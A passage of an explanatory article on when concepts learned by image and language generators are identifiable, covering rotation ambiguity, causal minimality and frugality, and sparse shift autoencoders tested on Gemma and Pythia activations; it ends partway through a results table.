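# Identifiable concepts in generative models: what causal minimality can guarantee for interpretation and control

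## What is an identifiable concept, and why is identifiability hard to get?

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of images, texts or other data how to produce new examples of the same kind. It works internally with numbers that are learned rather than chosen by hand. Researchers who want to understand or control the model try to interpret those numbers as concepts, such as the pose of an animal, the texture of its fur or the tone of a sentence. Identifiability theory, a branch of statistics, studies whether there is a single correct interpretation. A concept is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine it except for specified ambiguities, such as the order of the concepts or their units of measurement. Without identifiability, a second model can fit the data equally well with different concepts.

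In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that one assumption, causal minimality, can make concepts in image and text generators identifiable. It holds that the true causal model is the simplest of those that explain the data. Their theorems address a difficulty that dates back to the statistics of the 1950s.

### The parts of a generative model

The theory starts from latent-variable models. Such a model generates an observation x, such as an image, by first drawing unobserved variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ) from a prior distribution p(z), then applying a generator function f to turn them into x. The variables stand for latent concepts such as pose or fur texture. A common way to fit such a model is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which pairs an encoder network that estimates z from x with a decoder network that rebuilds x from z.

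Diffusion models, which many text-to-image generators use, start from random noise and remove some of it at each of many timesteps until an image remains. Kong and colleagues treat each timestep as a small encoder and decoder, in which the network extracts features from the noisy image and uses them to produce a cleaner one. Autoregressive language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Neither kind of model comes with a list of concepts, so researchers hope to find them in the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for a given input.

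A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If a feature is active mostly on pictures with whiskers, an analyst labels it "whiskers". Kong and colleagues accept that SAEs have been strikingly successful in practice, but object that they often lack theoretical guarantees, so the labels may partly reflect the analyst's own judgment.

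The last ingredient is the causal graph, a diagram of arrows from causes (parents) to effects (children). In the simplest latent-variable model, all the arrows run from the latent concepts to the pixels. More complex models can also include arrows between concepts, such as one from an animal's species to its fur.

### What the definition requires

A statistical model has parameters, and each setting of the parameters implies a probability distribution over the data. The model is identifiable if two different settings never imply the same distribution. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable, because enough tosses reveal that probability. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a Gaussian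 (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is at least zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so no number of tosses can tell these two settings apart.

All the pairs with the same ratio form an equivalence class, which is a set of solutions that fit the available evidence equally well. Researchers ask how large the class is and whether its members differ in ways that matter, but they rarely require it to have only one member.

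### Two concepts, rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose every image in a collection shows one grey disc on a black background, and only the disc's size z₁ and its brightness z₂ vary. The two are independent, and on a suitable scale each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The generator f draws the disc. Now define two new variables:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

These are the same points on a plane, described using axes turned by 45 degrees. Each w is again Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of w₁ and w₂ is (variance of z₂ − variance of z₁)/2, which is zero, so they are independent, because jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance always are. A second generator can turn the axes back, using z₁ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2 and z₂ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2, and then draw the disc as f does. The two models therefore produce the same probability distribution over pictures.

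The two models behave differently when someone edits a picture. In the second model, raising w₁ by one unit while holding w₂ fixed increases both size and brightness by about 0.71. Raising w₂ instead makes the disc brighter and smaller, so neither variable controls size alone. The variables are also easy to misinterpret. Because w₁ has a correlation of 0.71 with size, an analyst who checked only size might label it "size", although it tracks brightness equally well.

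Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees, because the density of the two Gaussians depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points is round and looks the same from every direction. Counting equations leads to the same conclusion. If f is linear and turns two latents into two observed numbers, it has four coefficients, but the covariances of the data supply only three distinct values, which leaves the angle undetermined. Statisticians met this problem long ago in factor analysis, the classical linear method for finding hidden factors behind data such as test scores. As Hyvärinen and colleagues note, VAEs and many related deep learning models also assume Gaussian latents, so they have the same rotation problem.

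### Grades of identifiability

Theorems in this field differ mainly in the size of the equivalence class they leave. In the table, z stands for the true concepts and ẑ for the variables a model has learned.

| Grade | Relation of learned to true variables | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Up to an invertible map | ẑ = m(z), with m any invertible function | Establishing that the information is present somewhere |
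| Up to a linear map | ẑ = Az + c, with A an invertible matrix | Finding a concept as a direction, with the help of labelled examples |
| Block | each learned group is an invertible function of one true group | Editing a whole group, such as everything about the background, and leaving the rest alone |
| Component-wise | ẑᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)), with each hᵢ invertible and π a reordering | Reading and editing one concept at a time |

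Without further assumptions, a model's latent variables z can be identified only up to an arbitrary invertible map. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026), a review of the field for statisticians, shows why. For any invertible map m, f(z) = f(m⁻¹(m(z))), so m(z) can replace z if the generator f is changed to apply m⁻¹ first.

Linear identifiability is useful, and large language models come close to it. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) explains that, in a class of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, two models with identical output distributions have representations that differ by an invertible linear map. According to *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), perfect training on infinite data would therefore give a GPT-style model the same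 penultimate-layer activations every time, up to such a map. A concept that forms a straight direction in one model then forms a straight direction in the other. But a rotation by 45 degrees is also a linear map, so the theorem does not rule out representations that mix size and brightness. With labels, a linear probe (a simple predictor trained on labelled activations) can find the direction along which to read size. But changing only size generally requires moving along a different direction, and finding that direction requires knowing how the other concepts are represented.

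Block identifiability suits coarser tasks. If "animal" and "background" are separate blocks, a user can change the background without affecting the animal, but cannot count on changing the animal's pose without also changing its fur. Block identifiability is neither stronger nor weaker than linear identifiability. Linear identifiability allows every concept to be mixed with every other, but only through weighted sums, while block identifiability keeps the groups separate and allows any invertible mixing within each.

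Kong and colleagues claim component-wise identifiability, which matches Moran and Aragam's definition of disentanglement. It rules out the rotated discs, because w₁ depends on two true variables. The functions hᵢ may still reverse the scale of the learned variable for size, or stretch it so that equal steps on the control change the size in the picture by unequal amounts.

The learned variable also comes without a name. Moran and Aragam warn that identifiability is not enough for interpretability. Their example is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Its components are well defined but often have no meaning to people. Tying a variable to a human concept requires outside information, such as labels or metadata, because what counts as meaningful depends on the use. For example, "size" may refer to the dimensions of an object or of a file.

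### The impossibility results

The discs were ambiguous because the Gaussian cloud is round, and for linear generators, using non-Gaussian latents removes the problem. If size and brightness each follow a uniform distribution, the cloud is a square, and a 45-degree turn makes it a diamond. When w₁ is extreme, w₂ must then be close to zero, so the rotated variables are no longer independent and the independence assumption rules them out. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to recover independent non-Gaussian latents up to order, sign and scale when the generator is linear and invertible.

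Realistic image generators are far from linear, and for nonlinear generators, independence is not enough to identify the latents. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the generator may be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions with independent latents, and they showed how to construct whole families of them. The underlying method, which the mathematician Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s, can be carried out on two columns of data, such as people's heights and weights. The first latent can be height, and the second can be a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together recover the original data. The first latent could instead be body mass index, with weight percentile among people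 with the same index as the second. These two are also independent and also recover the data. The same method works with any other smooth combination of height and weight as the first latent, so independence gives no reason to prefer one pair over another.

Machine-learning researchers had the same problem when they tried to learn disentangled representations, in which each variable captures one factor of variation, from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for two or more independent latents, infinitely many invertible maps leave the latents' distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. The disc example shows how to build such a map for non-Gaussian latents, by stretching each variable until it is Gaussian, rotating, and undoing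 the stretching. A method given only images cannot distinguish the original model from the scrambled one, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

To measure how much this mattered in practice, they trained more than 12,000 models using six methods that each added some pressure toward disentanglement to a VAE. They ran each method at six strengths with 50 random seeds on seven image data sets with known factors. The random seed and the tuning seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some runs produced well-disentangled models, but the researchers found no way to pick these out without the true labels. This is a serious limitation for anyone working with real photographs, which lack such labels.

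The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but real images may have structure that a method can exploit, so Locatello and colleagues do not conclude that disentanglement is hopeless. They require assumptions that narrow the models down to particular solutions and are also true of the data, so that the chosen solution is the real one. A preference for simple models can narrow the choice by itself, but whether it selects the real solution depends on how the images were produced.

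More data cannot replace such assumptions. The two disc models give every picture the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly one no matter how many pictures are observed. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a basic method that copies the labels of the nearest known examples becomes reliable as the data grow without limit.

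A better fit does not help either, since both disc models already fit perfectly. Imperfect fit adds another difficulty, even where a theorem exists. The linear result for language models assumes that two models have exactly the same output distribution, but every trained model fits only approximately. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* constructs pairs of models whose distributions are very close in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another), but whose representations differ by a nonlinear map and are highly dissimilar. A low training loss therefore does not by itself guarantee that the theorem's conclusion holds, even approximately.

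### What a label or caption adds

One way to make the latents identifiable is to observe an auxiliary variable u alongside each data point. It can be a class label, a time stamp or almost anything else that goes along with a change in the latents. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) developed this idea in general form in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, and Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) applied it to VAEs in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. The theory assumes that the latents are independent of one another for each value of u, that their distribution shifts as u changes, and that the generator stays the same.

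Suppose each disc picture has a label, "day" or "night". Among the night pictures, size and brightness both have variance 1, as before. Among the day pictures, brightness still has variance 1 but size has variance 4, so the cloud of day pictures is an ellipse stretched along the size axis. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the covariance of w₁ and w₂ among the day pictures is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The rotated model is therefore ruled out, because the theory requires the variables to be independent given the label.

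A label that only shifts the latents' averages may not be enough. If the day pictures had larger discs on average but the same spread, their cloud would be round with a different centre, and rotating the clouds would leave them round. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the linear ambiguity remains when the latents are Gaussian and only their means change with u.

The distributions of the concepts must also vary enough across values of the label u. If both the mean and the variance of n concepts can change, the theorem requires 2n + 1 values of u whose effects on those means and variances are not redundant, which is five values for two concepts and 21 for ten. Requirements of this kind are called sufficient variability. Each additional value of u adds independence conditions that a scrambled solution must also satisfy. With enough variation, some smoothness, and a generator that never maps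 two different settings of the latents to the same noise-free output, the concepts are component-wise identifiable.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method, a VAE whose prior depends on u, on artificial data in which five known sources passed through a neural network. The data came in 40 segments of 1,000 samples, with the segment number as u. They matched each learned variable to the true source it correlated with best. The average correlation was above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the sources. The data satisfied the theorem's assumptions by construction, so the experiment shows that the method works when those assumptions hold. It does not test whether the labels on real images vary the latents in the required way. The published paper also claimed the result for discrete observations, but the researchers withdrew that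 claim after finding an error in the proof. Text is discrete, so a guarantee for language models needs a separate argument.

Captions in a text-to-image model play a different role from the auxiliary variable that Khemakhem and colleagues assume. *Factored Generative Models through Mechanism Diversity* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, points out that these models draw their initial noise from the same Gaussian whatever the prompt, and that the prompt changes the generator instead. Under the submission's theorem for this case, 2d + 1 prompts that change the generator in sufficiently different ways would give component-wise identifiability of d latents. But the theorem also requires that certain derivatives of the true and learned generators span no common direction, and a learned generator identical to the true one would violate this condition. As it stands, the theorem therefore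 gives little assurance that captions make the latents identifiable.

### Richer data or a narrower model

Labels are one remedy for a lack of identifiability. Moran and Aragam divide such remedies into two kinds, those that gather richer data from different environments and those that restrict the form of the model.

The richest data come from interventions, in which an experimenter changes one latent variable from outside, as a biologist does by switching off a gene. Interventions matter most for recovering the causal graph as well as the concepts. Knowing the latent variables is not enough to determine which causes which, because the joint distribution of two dependent variables is compatible with an arrow in either direction. Moran and Aragam cite a 2023 result by Squires and colleagues showing that, even with a linear generator, recovering the causal graph in general requires at least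 one intervention on every latent concept. Large collections of web images have captions but no record of anyone changing one concept while holding the others fixed.

The remaining option is to restrict the model, which needs no extra data, but the restrictions must be justified in some other way. Hyvarinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the generator preserves angles, and some further assumptions hold, the solution for two latents is unique up to a rotation. Other restrictions concern the prior. Moran and Aragam describe work by Kivva and colleagues, who replace the single round Gaussian with a mixture of several distinct Gaussians. Arbitrary rotations no longer leave the distribution unchanged, and under suitable conditions on the generator the latents become identifiable without any labels. A third kind of restriction limits which concepts may influence which observations. Causal minimality,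 as Kong and colleagues formulate it, is a restriction of this kind.

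## What does causal minimality assume?

Causal minimality comes from causal discovery, where researchers try to work out a causal graph from statistics without experiments. The variables are usually observed, such as the use of a drug and the onset of a disease, so only the arrows between them are unknown. They have proposed several assumptions that favour simple graphs, and the one Kong and colleagues state is stronger than the textbook version of causal minimality.

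### The textbook definition

Under the Markov condition, a causal graph implies that once the values of a variable's parents are known, no other variables give further information about it, except its own direct and indirect effects. In the graph rain → wet road → accidents, someone who knows how wet the road is cannot predict accidents any better by learning whether it rained, so rain and accidents are independent given the state of the road. A graph fits the data if the data contain every independence that the graph implies.

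Adding arrows to a causal graph never makes it fit the data worse. *The Frugal Inference of Causal Relations* (Forster, Raskutti and colleagues, 2018) points out that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independence, so it fits any data. Causal discovery therefore needs a rule besides fit for leaving arrows out.

The textbook rule is the minimality condition from Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines's *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. A graph is minimal if it fits the data and none of its proper subgraphs does. A proper subgraph has all the same variables but lacks at least one of the arrows, as Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf define it in their textbook chapter *Multivariate Causal Models*. Removing any arrow from a minimal graph therefore implies an independence that the data lack. For example, if X and Y are independent, the graph X → Y fits the data but is not minimal,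 because the graph with no arrow between them also fits.

When the order of the variables is known, the minimality and Markov conditions can together determine the whole graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes a theorem by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that establishes this when only earlier variables can cause later ones, no relevant variable is unobserved, and every combination of values has some chance of occurring. An analyst takes each variable in turn and rules out as a direct cause every earlier variable that adds no information about it once the other earlier variables are known. Without a known order, minimality narrows down the graph much less, because it compares a graph only with its own subgraphs. Every ordering of the variables has its own minimal graph, and the arrows can point in different directions in these graphs.

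### From subgraphs to the fewest arrows

Other assumptions compare a graph with all its rivals.

| Assumption | What it requires of the true graph |
|---|---|
| Markov condition | The data contain every independence that the graph implies |
| Textbook minimality | The graph fits, and no proper subgraph of it does |
| Pearl's minimality | The graph fits, and no other fitting graph implies all the same independences and at least one more |
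| Frugality | The graph fits, and no other fitting graph has fewer arrows |
| Causal faithfulness | The graph fits, and the data contain no independence that the graph does not imply |

Zhang (2013), in *A comparison of three Occam's razors for Markovian causal models*, analysed the two minimality conditions and faithfulness, and found each stronger than the last. Forster and colleagues added frugality. Lam's broader survey, *Causal Razors* (2023), confirms the order in the table, where each assumption implies all those above it.

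Frugality can hold even when faithfulness is violated. In an example from Forster and colleagues, intelligence and networking skills both raise a scientist's chance of a Nobel Prize, and intelligent people are more likely to attend schools that teach networking. Among laureates, intelligence and schooling would tend to be negatively related, since a winner who lacks one advantage probably has the other. This could exactly offset the positive effect of intelligence on schooling, making the two independent among laureates. No graph is then faithful to the data, but the true graph is still the only one with the fewest arrows.

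If simplicity means having few arrows, Kong and colleagues' version of causal minimality is frugality plus the claim that the simplest model is unique. They cite Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines for the principle, but textbook minimality does not support every use they make of it. For instance, they argue from simplicity that a whole, such as a bicycle, is an effect of its parts rather than their cause. Textbook minimality cannot decide between these options, because it only compares a graph with its subgraphs, and reversing the arrows does not produce a subgraph.

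### When two causal paths cancel

A small example shows how much the stronger principle adds. Let X, e₁ and e₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Y = X + e₁ and Z = Y − X + e₂

The true graph has three arrows, X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z. But substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = e₁ + e₂, which does not contain X. X raises Z through Y and lowers it directly by the same amount, so X and Z are independent.

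The true graph still meets the textbook definition, because the data contradict every attempt to remove an arrow:

- Without X → Z, the graph would imply that X and Z are independent given Y, but their covariance given Y is −0.5.
- Without Y → Z, it would imply that Y and Z are independent given X, but their covariance given X is 1.
- Without X → Y, it would imply that X and Y are independent, but their covariance is 1.

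A different graph, X → Y ← Z, fits the same data with only two arrows. The only independence it implies is between X and Z, which holds. In this rival model, Z is Gaussian with variance 2 and Y = X + Z/2 + e₃, where e₃ is independent noise with variance 0.5. The joint distribution is exactly the same as under the true equations, so more data cannot distinguish the two models. Both graphs satisfy textbook minimality, but only the false one satisfies Pearl's minimality, frugality and faithfulness.

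The mistake matters to anyone who wants to change the system. In reality, raising Y by one unit while holding X fixed raises Z by one unit. According to the two-arrow graph, Z would not change, and raising Z by one unit would raise Y by half a unit.

The standard example, which Forster and colleagues take from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, concerns birth control pills and thrombosis. The pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, and pregnancy can cause thrombosis. If the two effects cancel exactly, pill use and thrombosis are independent, and the simplest graph has thrombosis causing pregnancy. Photographs can have a similar structure. Bright surroundings make a picture brighter, but they also lead an automatic camera to shorten the exposure, which makes the picture darker. With a good camera, the two effects nearly cancel.

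Some cancellations can be detected from the data. Suppose the analyst also measures a blood chemical through which pregnancy causes thrombosis. With four variables, no graph is faithful to the data, so the analyst can tell that faithfulness has failed. Two graphs now tie for the fewest arrows, and one of them is true. With only the original three variables, the analyst can't detect the failure, because the false graph is faithful to the data. If the analyst assumes only frugality, data can never show that the assumption is false, as Lam notes, because some graph always has the fewest arrows.

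Kong and colleagues also assume faithfulness, which excludes the cancelling example from their theory. Their stronger principle is then a smaller additional assumption than it first appears, because Forster and colleagues show that whenever a faithful graph exists, the faithful graphs are exactly the graphs with the fewest arrows. But this result compares graphs over one fixed set of variables, whereas in a generative model the variables are unknown, and candidate models may differ in their concepts as well as their arrows. Faithfulness alone therefore does not establish that the model with the simplest graph has the right concepts.

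An assumption about the form of the equations can also pick out the true graph when simplicity would choose the wrong one. If the noise in the example were not Gaussian, e₃ could not be independent of Z. We could then recover the true three-arrow graph using a theorem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also assumes linear equations, independent noise and no hidden common causes, but not faithfulness.

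### Few arrows and few states

Which model is simplest depends on what is counted. Fortuin (2026), in workshop slides on model choice, argues that simplicity can in practice be defined only relative to a prior belief or a way of representing the problem. Even two natural measures, the number of arrows in a graph and the number of parameters, can disagree. Lam constructs a case with four two-valued variables and one three-valued variable, in which the graph with the fewest arrows needs 37 parameters and a graph with more arrows needs only 35. This happens because the number of parameters for a discrete variable multiplies with each parent. A variable with four two-valued parents needs a separate set of probabilities for each of their 16 combinations, so one heavily connected variable can need more parameters than several lightly connected ones.

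Kong and colleagues apply causal minimality differently to visual and textual concepts. For visual concepts, they assume that each concept has few direct connections to others. They don't count possible values because these concepts are continuous, like the angle of a head. Their textual concepts are discrete, so having too many states can also make a learned concept too complicated. They therefore assume that each textual concept has few states. For example, if a variable for tone has two separate "formal" states that lead to the same probabilities for everything else, merging them loses nothing.

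Each demand can be an assumption about the world or a constraint on the learner. Lam, following Zhang, calls the first ontological and the second methodological. For example, we can assume that the true graph has the fewest arrows, which is a claim about how the data arose and may be false. We can also have a program reject every graph that does not have the fewest arrows, which it can do whether or not that claim is true.

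Kong and colleagues' theorem for images both assumes that the true graph is sparse enough to give each concept a distinctive pattern of connections and requires that no learned concept have more parents than its true counterpart. An engineer can encourage the learner to use few connections, but cannot make the true graph sparse. The engineer also does not know how many parents the true concepts have, and so does not know the exact limit to impose. Without that limit, the learner may return a dense model with mixed concepts even when the true graph is sparse. If the true graph is not sparse, a constrained learner may return a simple graph that is wrong, as in the cancelling example.

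The theorem relies on these narrower conditions rather than on the general principle that the true model is the simplest of all models that fit. Its credibility therefore depends more on the conditions than on the principle.

### Does the world have simple causal structure?

The case for textbook minimality is strong because the condition follows almost directly from what many philosophers mean by a cause. On the interventionist view, an arrow from X to Y means that changing X from outside, with Y's other parents held fixed, would change Y or its probabilities. *How Occam's Razor Provides a Neat Definition of Direct Causation* (Gebharter and Schurz, 2014) shows that Occam's razor implies this definition when the Markov condition holds and suitable interventions exist. Conversely, *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2011) derives textbook minimality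 from the interventionist view, provided that every combination of values has a positive probability. Under that assumption, an arrow that makes a difference under intervention must also make a detectable difference in the observational data.

The proviso excludes deterministic relationships. Suppose Y always equals X, and both influence Z. Anyone who knows Y already knows X, so the graph without X → Z fits the data, even though setting X and Y independently would show that X affects Z. Zhang and Spirtes argue that minimality still has a pragmatic justification in such cases. This justification depends on how people will use the graph to reason about what would happen under other conditions.

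In Kong and colleagues' equation, a higher-level concept is a deterministic function of its lower-level parts, with no noise term. Such determinism can violate faithfulness. Li, Dai and colleagues warn in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* that deterministic relationships cause problems for methods that build graphs from independence tests. These methods include the PC algorithm, which Kong and colleagues suggest for connecting concepts across levels.

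The usual argument for faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. Replace the numbers in the example with general coefficients, so that Y = aX + e₁ and Z = bY + cX + e₂. The covariance of X and Z is then ab + c, which is zero only if c is exactly −ab. If the three coefficients were drawn from any smooth distribution, the chance of this would be zero. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved a general version of this result for linear models. The online notebook *Graphical Causal Models* compares unfaithfulness to an elaborate conspiracy that almost any change in the system would break up. Data from varied settings should therefore reveal many cancellations that data from a single setting would not.

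Two replies weaken this argument. First, finite data cannot distinguish exact cancellation from near-cancellation, which is much more common. If X's direct effect on Z in the example were −0.95 instead of −1, the correlation between X and Z would be about 0.035. With 1,000 samples, a standard test at the 5% level would fail to detect this correlation about four times in five. Lam cites work by Caroline Uhler and colleagues showing that such near-violations are frequent.

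The other reply is that coefficients in natural and engineered systems are not set at random. Lam cites the philosopher Holly Andersen's argument that systems which have evolved towards an equilibrium tend to have balanced effects. A thermostat turns up the heating just enough to offset cold weather, so the indoor temperature can be nearly independent of the outdoor temperature. An automatic camera is another such system, and its photographs are common in the training data for image generators.

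Frugality needs a further defence because it still selects a graph when no graph is faithful. Forster and colleagues argue that a graph with fewer arrows is more informative. They show that each missing arrow corresponds to one basic independence that the data could have contradicted, so such a graph rules out more possible data sets. They connect this with the philosopher Karl Popper's preference for theories that make more falsifiable claims. In the cancelling example, dependence between X and Z would have ruled out the two-arrow graph, but no data could have ruled out the three-arrow graph.

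This justifies testing the simpler graph first, but it is only weak evidence that the graph is true, since the two-arrow graph passes its test and is still false. Forster and colleagues accept that frugality recovers the true graph in more cases than faithfulness does, but with a greater risk of choosing a wrong one. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm an error would do. A wrong graph may do little harm if it only suggests which edits to try on a picture, because the user can see the result. It is more dangerous when it is the only evidence about what a concept controls. In that case, intervening on the concept is a better test than the simplicity of the graph.

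## How can sparsity rule out mixed-up concepts?

If two disc pictures differ only in size, they differ in both of the rotated variables w₁ and w₂. A model with mixed concepts then needs two changes to describe a single change in size. A learner that must explain the data with few changes can reject such a model even though it fits the data perfectly.

The simplest theorem based on this idea concerns language models. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) prove it for a network that learns from the differences between texts.

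### Learning from pairs of texts

A sparse shift autoencoder takes two texts, subtracts the language model's activations for one from its activations for the other, and describes the difference as a combination of a few concept changes. An ordinary sparse autoencoder models the activations of single texts. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, the two texts are "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The descriptive adjective, colour and texture change, while the shape and the object stay the same. The method doesn't need labels showing which concepts changed.

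The theory assumes that the language model stores concepts linearly, so that its activations are z = Ac, where c lists the values of all the concepts and A is a fixed matrix. A model may store far more concepts than it has activations, in which case nobody can recover c from z. Subtraction makes the problem smaller. Concepts that never change within a pair cancel out, which leaves

δᶻ = A_V δᶜ

Here δᶻ is the difference in activations, V is the set of concepts that change in some pairs, δᶜ lists their changes, and A_V contains the columns of A for those concepts. Joshi and colleagues assume that different concept changes always produce different activation differences. This requires at least as many activations as varying concepts, which is plausible when a model has thousands of activations.

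The network has a linear encoder r, which estimates the concept changes, and a linear decoder q, which rebuilds the activation difference (both may also add a constant). Training solves the problem

minimise E‖δᶻ − q(r(δᶻ))‖² subject to E‖r(δᶻ)‖₀ ≤ β

The first expression is the average squared error. The symbol ‖·‖₀ gives the number of nonzero entries, so β limits the average number of concepts the network may change per pair.

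Joshi and colleagues' first proposition shows that, without the limit, if the true changes point in enough directions to span the whole space of varying concepts, every best solution has a decoder equal to A_V L, where L is some invertible matrix. A decoder equal to A_V, with a matching encoder, rebuilds every difference exactly, so any other best solution must do so too. It therefore can't lose any of the dimensions along which the concepts vary, and a linear map that loses none is invertible. This result is called linear identifiability, and it still allows every learned variable to mix all the concepts.

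The second proposition adds the limit and sets β to the true average number of changing concepts. Under two further conditions on the pairs, L can then only reorder and rescale the concepts.

### Counting the changes

Suppose only the first of two concepts changes in a third of the pairs, by an amount x₁. In another third only the second changes, by x₂, and in the rest both change. The amounts vary continuously. The table shows the number of nonzero entries under the true description, under the 45-degree rotation, and under a milder mixture that replaces only the first variable with a sum.

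| What changes | True: (x₁, x₂) | Rotated: (x₁ + x₂, x₂ − x₁)/√2 | Partly mixed: (x₁ + x₂, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first concept | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the second concept | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both concepts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 4/3 | 2 | 5/3 |

Setting β = 4/3 allows the true description and excludes both mixtures. A looser limit would weaken the guarantee, since β = 5/3 would allow the partial mixture and β = 2 would also allow the rotation.

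Joshi and colleagues take the general proof from a 2023 paper led by Sébastien Lachapelle, and it follows the same reasoning. Each learned variable is a weighted sum of true changes. Because L is invertible, we can pair every true concept with a different learned variable that contains it. The learned variable is then active whenever its paired concept changes, so the total count can never fall below the true count. To stay within the limit, the variable must also be inactive whenever its paired concept stays fixed. It therefore cannot contain a second concept that sometimes changes without the first.

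This explains why the first condition requires that, for any two concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second. If the two always change together, the true and rotated averages are both 2, so no limit can separate them. Partial overlap can cause the same problem. Suppose half the pairs change only language and the other half change both language and gender. The true average is 1.5, and so is the average for a model that replaces its language variable with the sum of the two changes. Raising gender in that model while holding the other variable fixed would also change the language.

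The second condition is that the sizes of the changes follow a continuous distribution. If every change had size 1, the mixture (x₁ − x₂, x₂) would have one active entry when only the first concept changes, two when only the second does, and one when both do, because 1 − 1 = 0. Averaged over these three cases, the mixture and the true concepts both have 4/3 active entries, so sparsity can't tell them apart. Such exact cancellations resemble the cancelling causal paths that mislead a search for the simplest graph. They are a concern for concepts like grammatical gender, which tend to take discrete values rather than vary by degree.

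Two further gaps separate the proposition from the trained network. First, nobody knows the true β for real text, so Joshi and colleagues choose the setting at which training runs from different random seeds agree best. Second, the network limits the sum of the entries' absolute sizes rather than the number of nonzero entries, because counts are hard to optimise. The two measures can rank descriptions differently. Suppose both concepts change in 90% of pairs and each changes alone in 5%, with changes spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average count is still lower for the true description than for the rotated one, 1.9 against 2. But the average sum of sizes is 0.95 for the true description and about 0.92 for the rotated one, so a limit on size would allow the rotation. Joshi and colleagues call suitable normalisation crucial when using this substitute, but their proof covers only the count.

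### Why linear identifiability cannot steer one concept

A user steers with learned variable k by adding column k of the decoder to the activations. If the decoder is known only to equal A_V L, that column is A_V times column k of L. Adding it has the same effect as changing every concept j by L_jk, just as changing either variable in the rotated disc model changed both size and brightness.

Someone who knew L could undo the mixing. But finding L requires, for every concept, pairs known to differ only in that concept, and the method was meant to avoid needing such pairs. Once sparsity has reduced L to a reordering and rescaling, each column moves one concept. The user still has to test each column to learn which concept it moves and in which direction.

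The result also depends on what the learner must match. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) considers steering vectors that researchers judge only by the model's output. Some directions in activation space have no effect on the output, at least to a linear approximation, so adding one to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged. Joshi and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because their decoder must rebuild the whole activation difference, including any parts that do not affect the output.

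### How well does it work?

The sparse shift autoencoder recovers concepts almost perfectly on artificial data that satisfy the assumptions. Joshi and colleagues drew concept changes from a uniform distribution and mixed them with a dense matrix. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between matched learned and true variables, where a perfect score is 1. With ten concepts, up to seven of which changed at once, the autoencoder scored 0.993 and a linear baseline scored 0.769.

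For the language tests, they used final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Four data sets contain roughly 100 to 200 word pairs each. One changes English household words to French, and another changes masculine words to feminine ones. A third, like the worked example, changes gender, language or both, in equal shares. The fourth pairs English with either French or German, which the researchers treat as correlated concepts. The other four data sets contain longer texts about truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, refusals, and people's professions and gender (Bias in Bios).

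The baselines were large published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for each model, three kinds of SAE that the researchers trained themselves, and a linear probe, which has access to the labels. The table gives MCC scores and includes only the best SAE in each case.

| Data | Gemma: shift method | Gemma: best SAE | Gemma: probe | Pythia: shift method | Pythia: best SAE | Pythia: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
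| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
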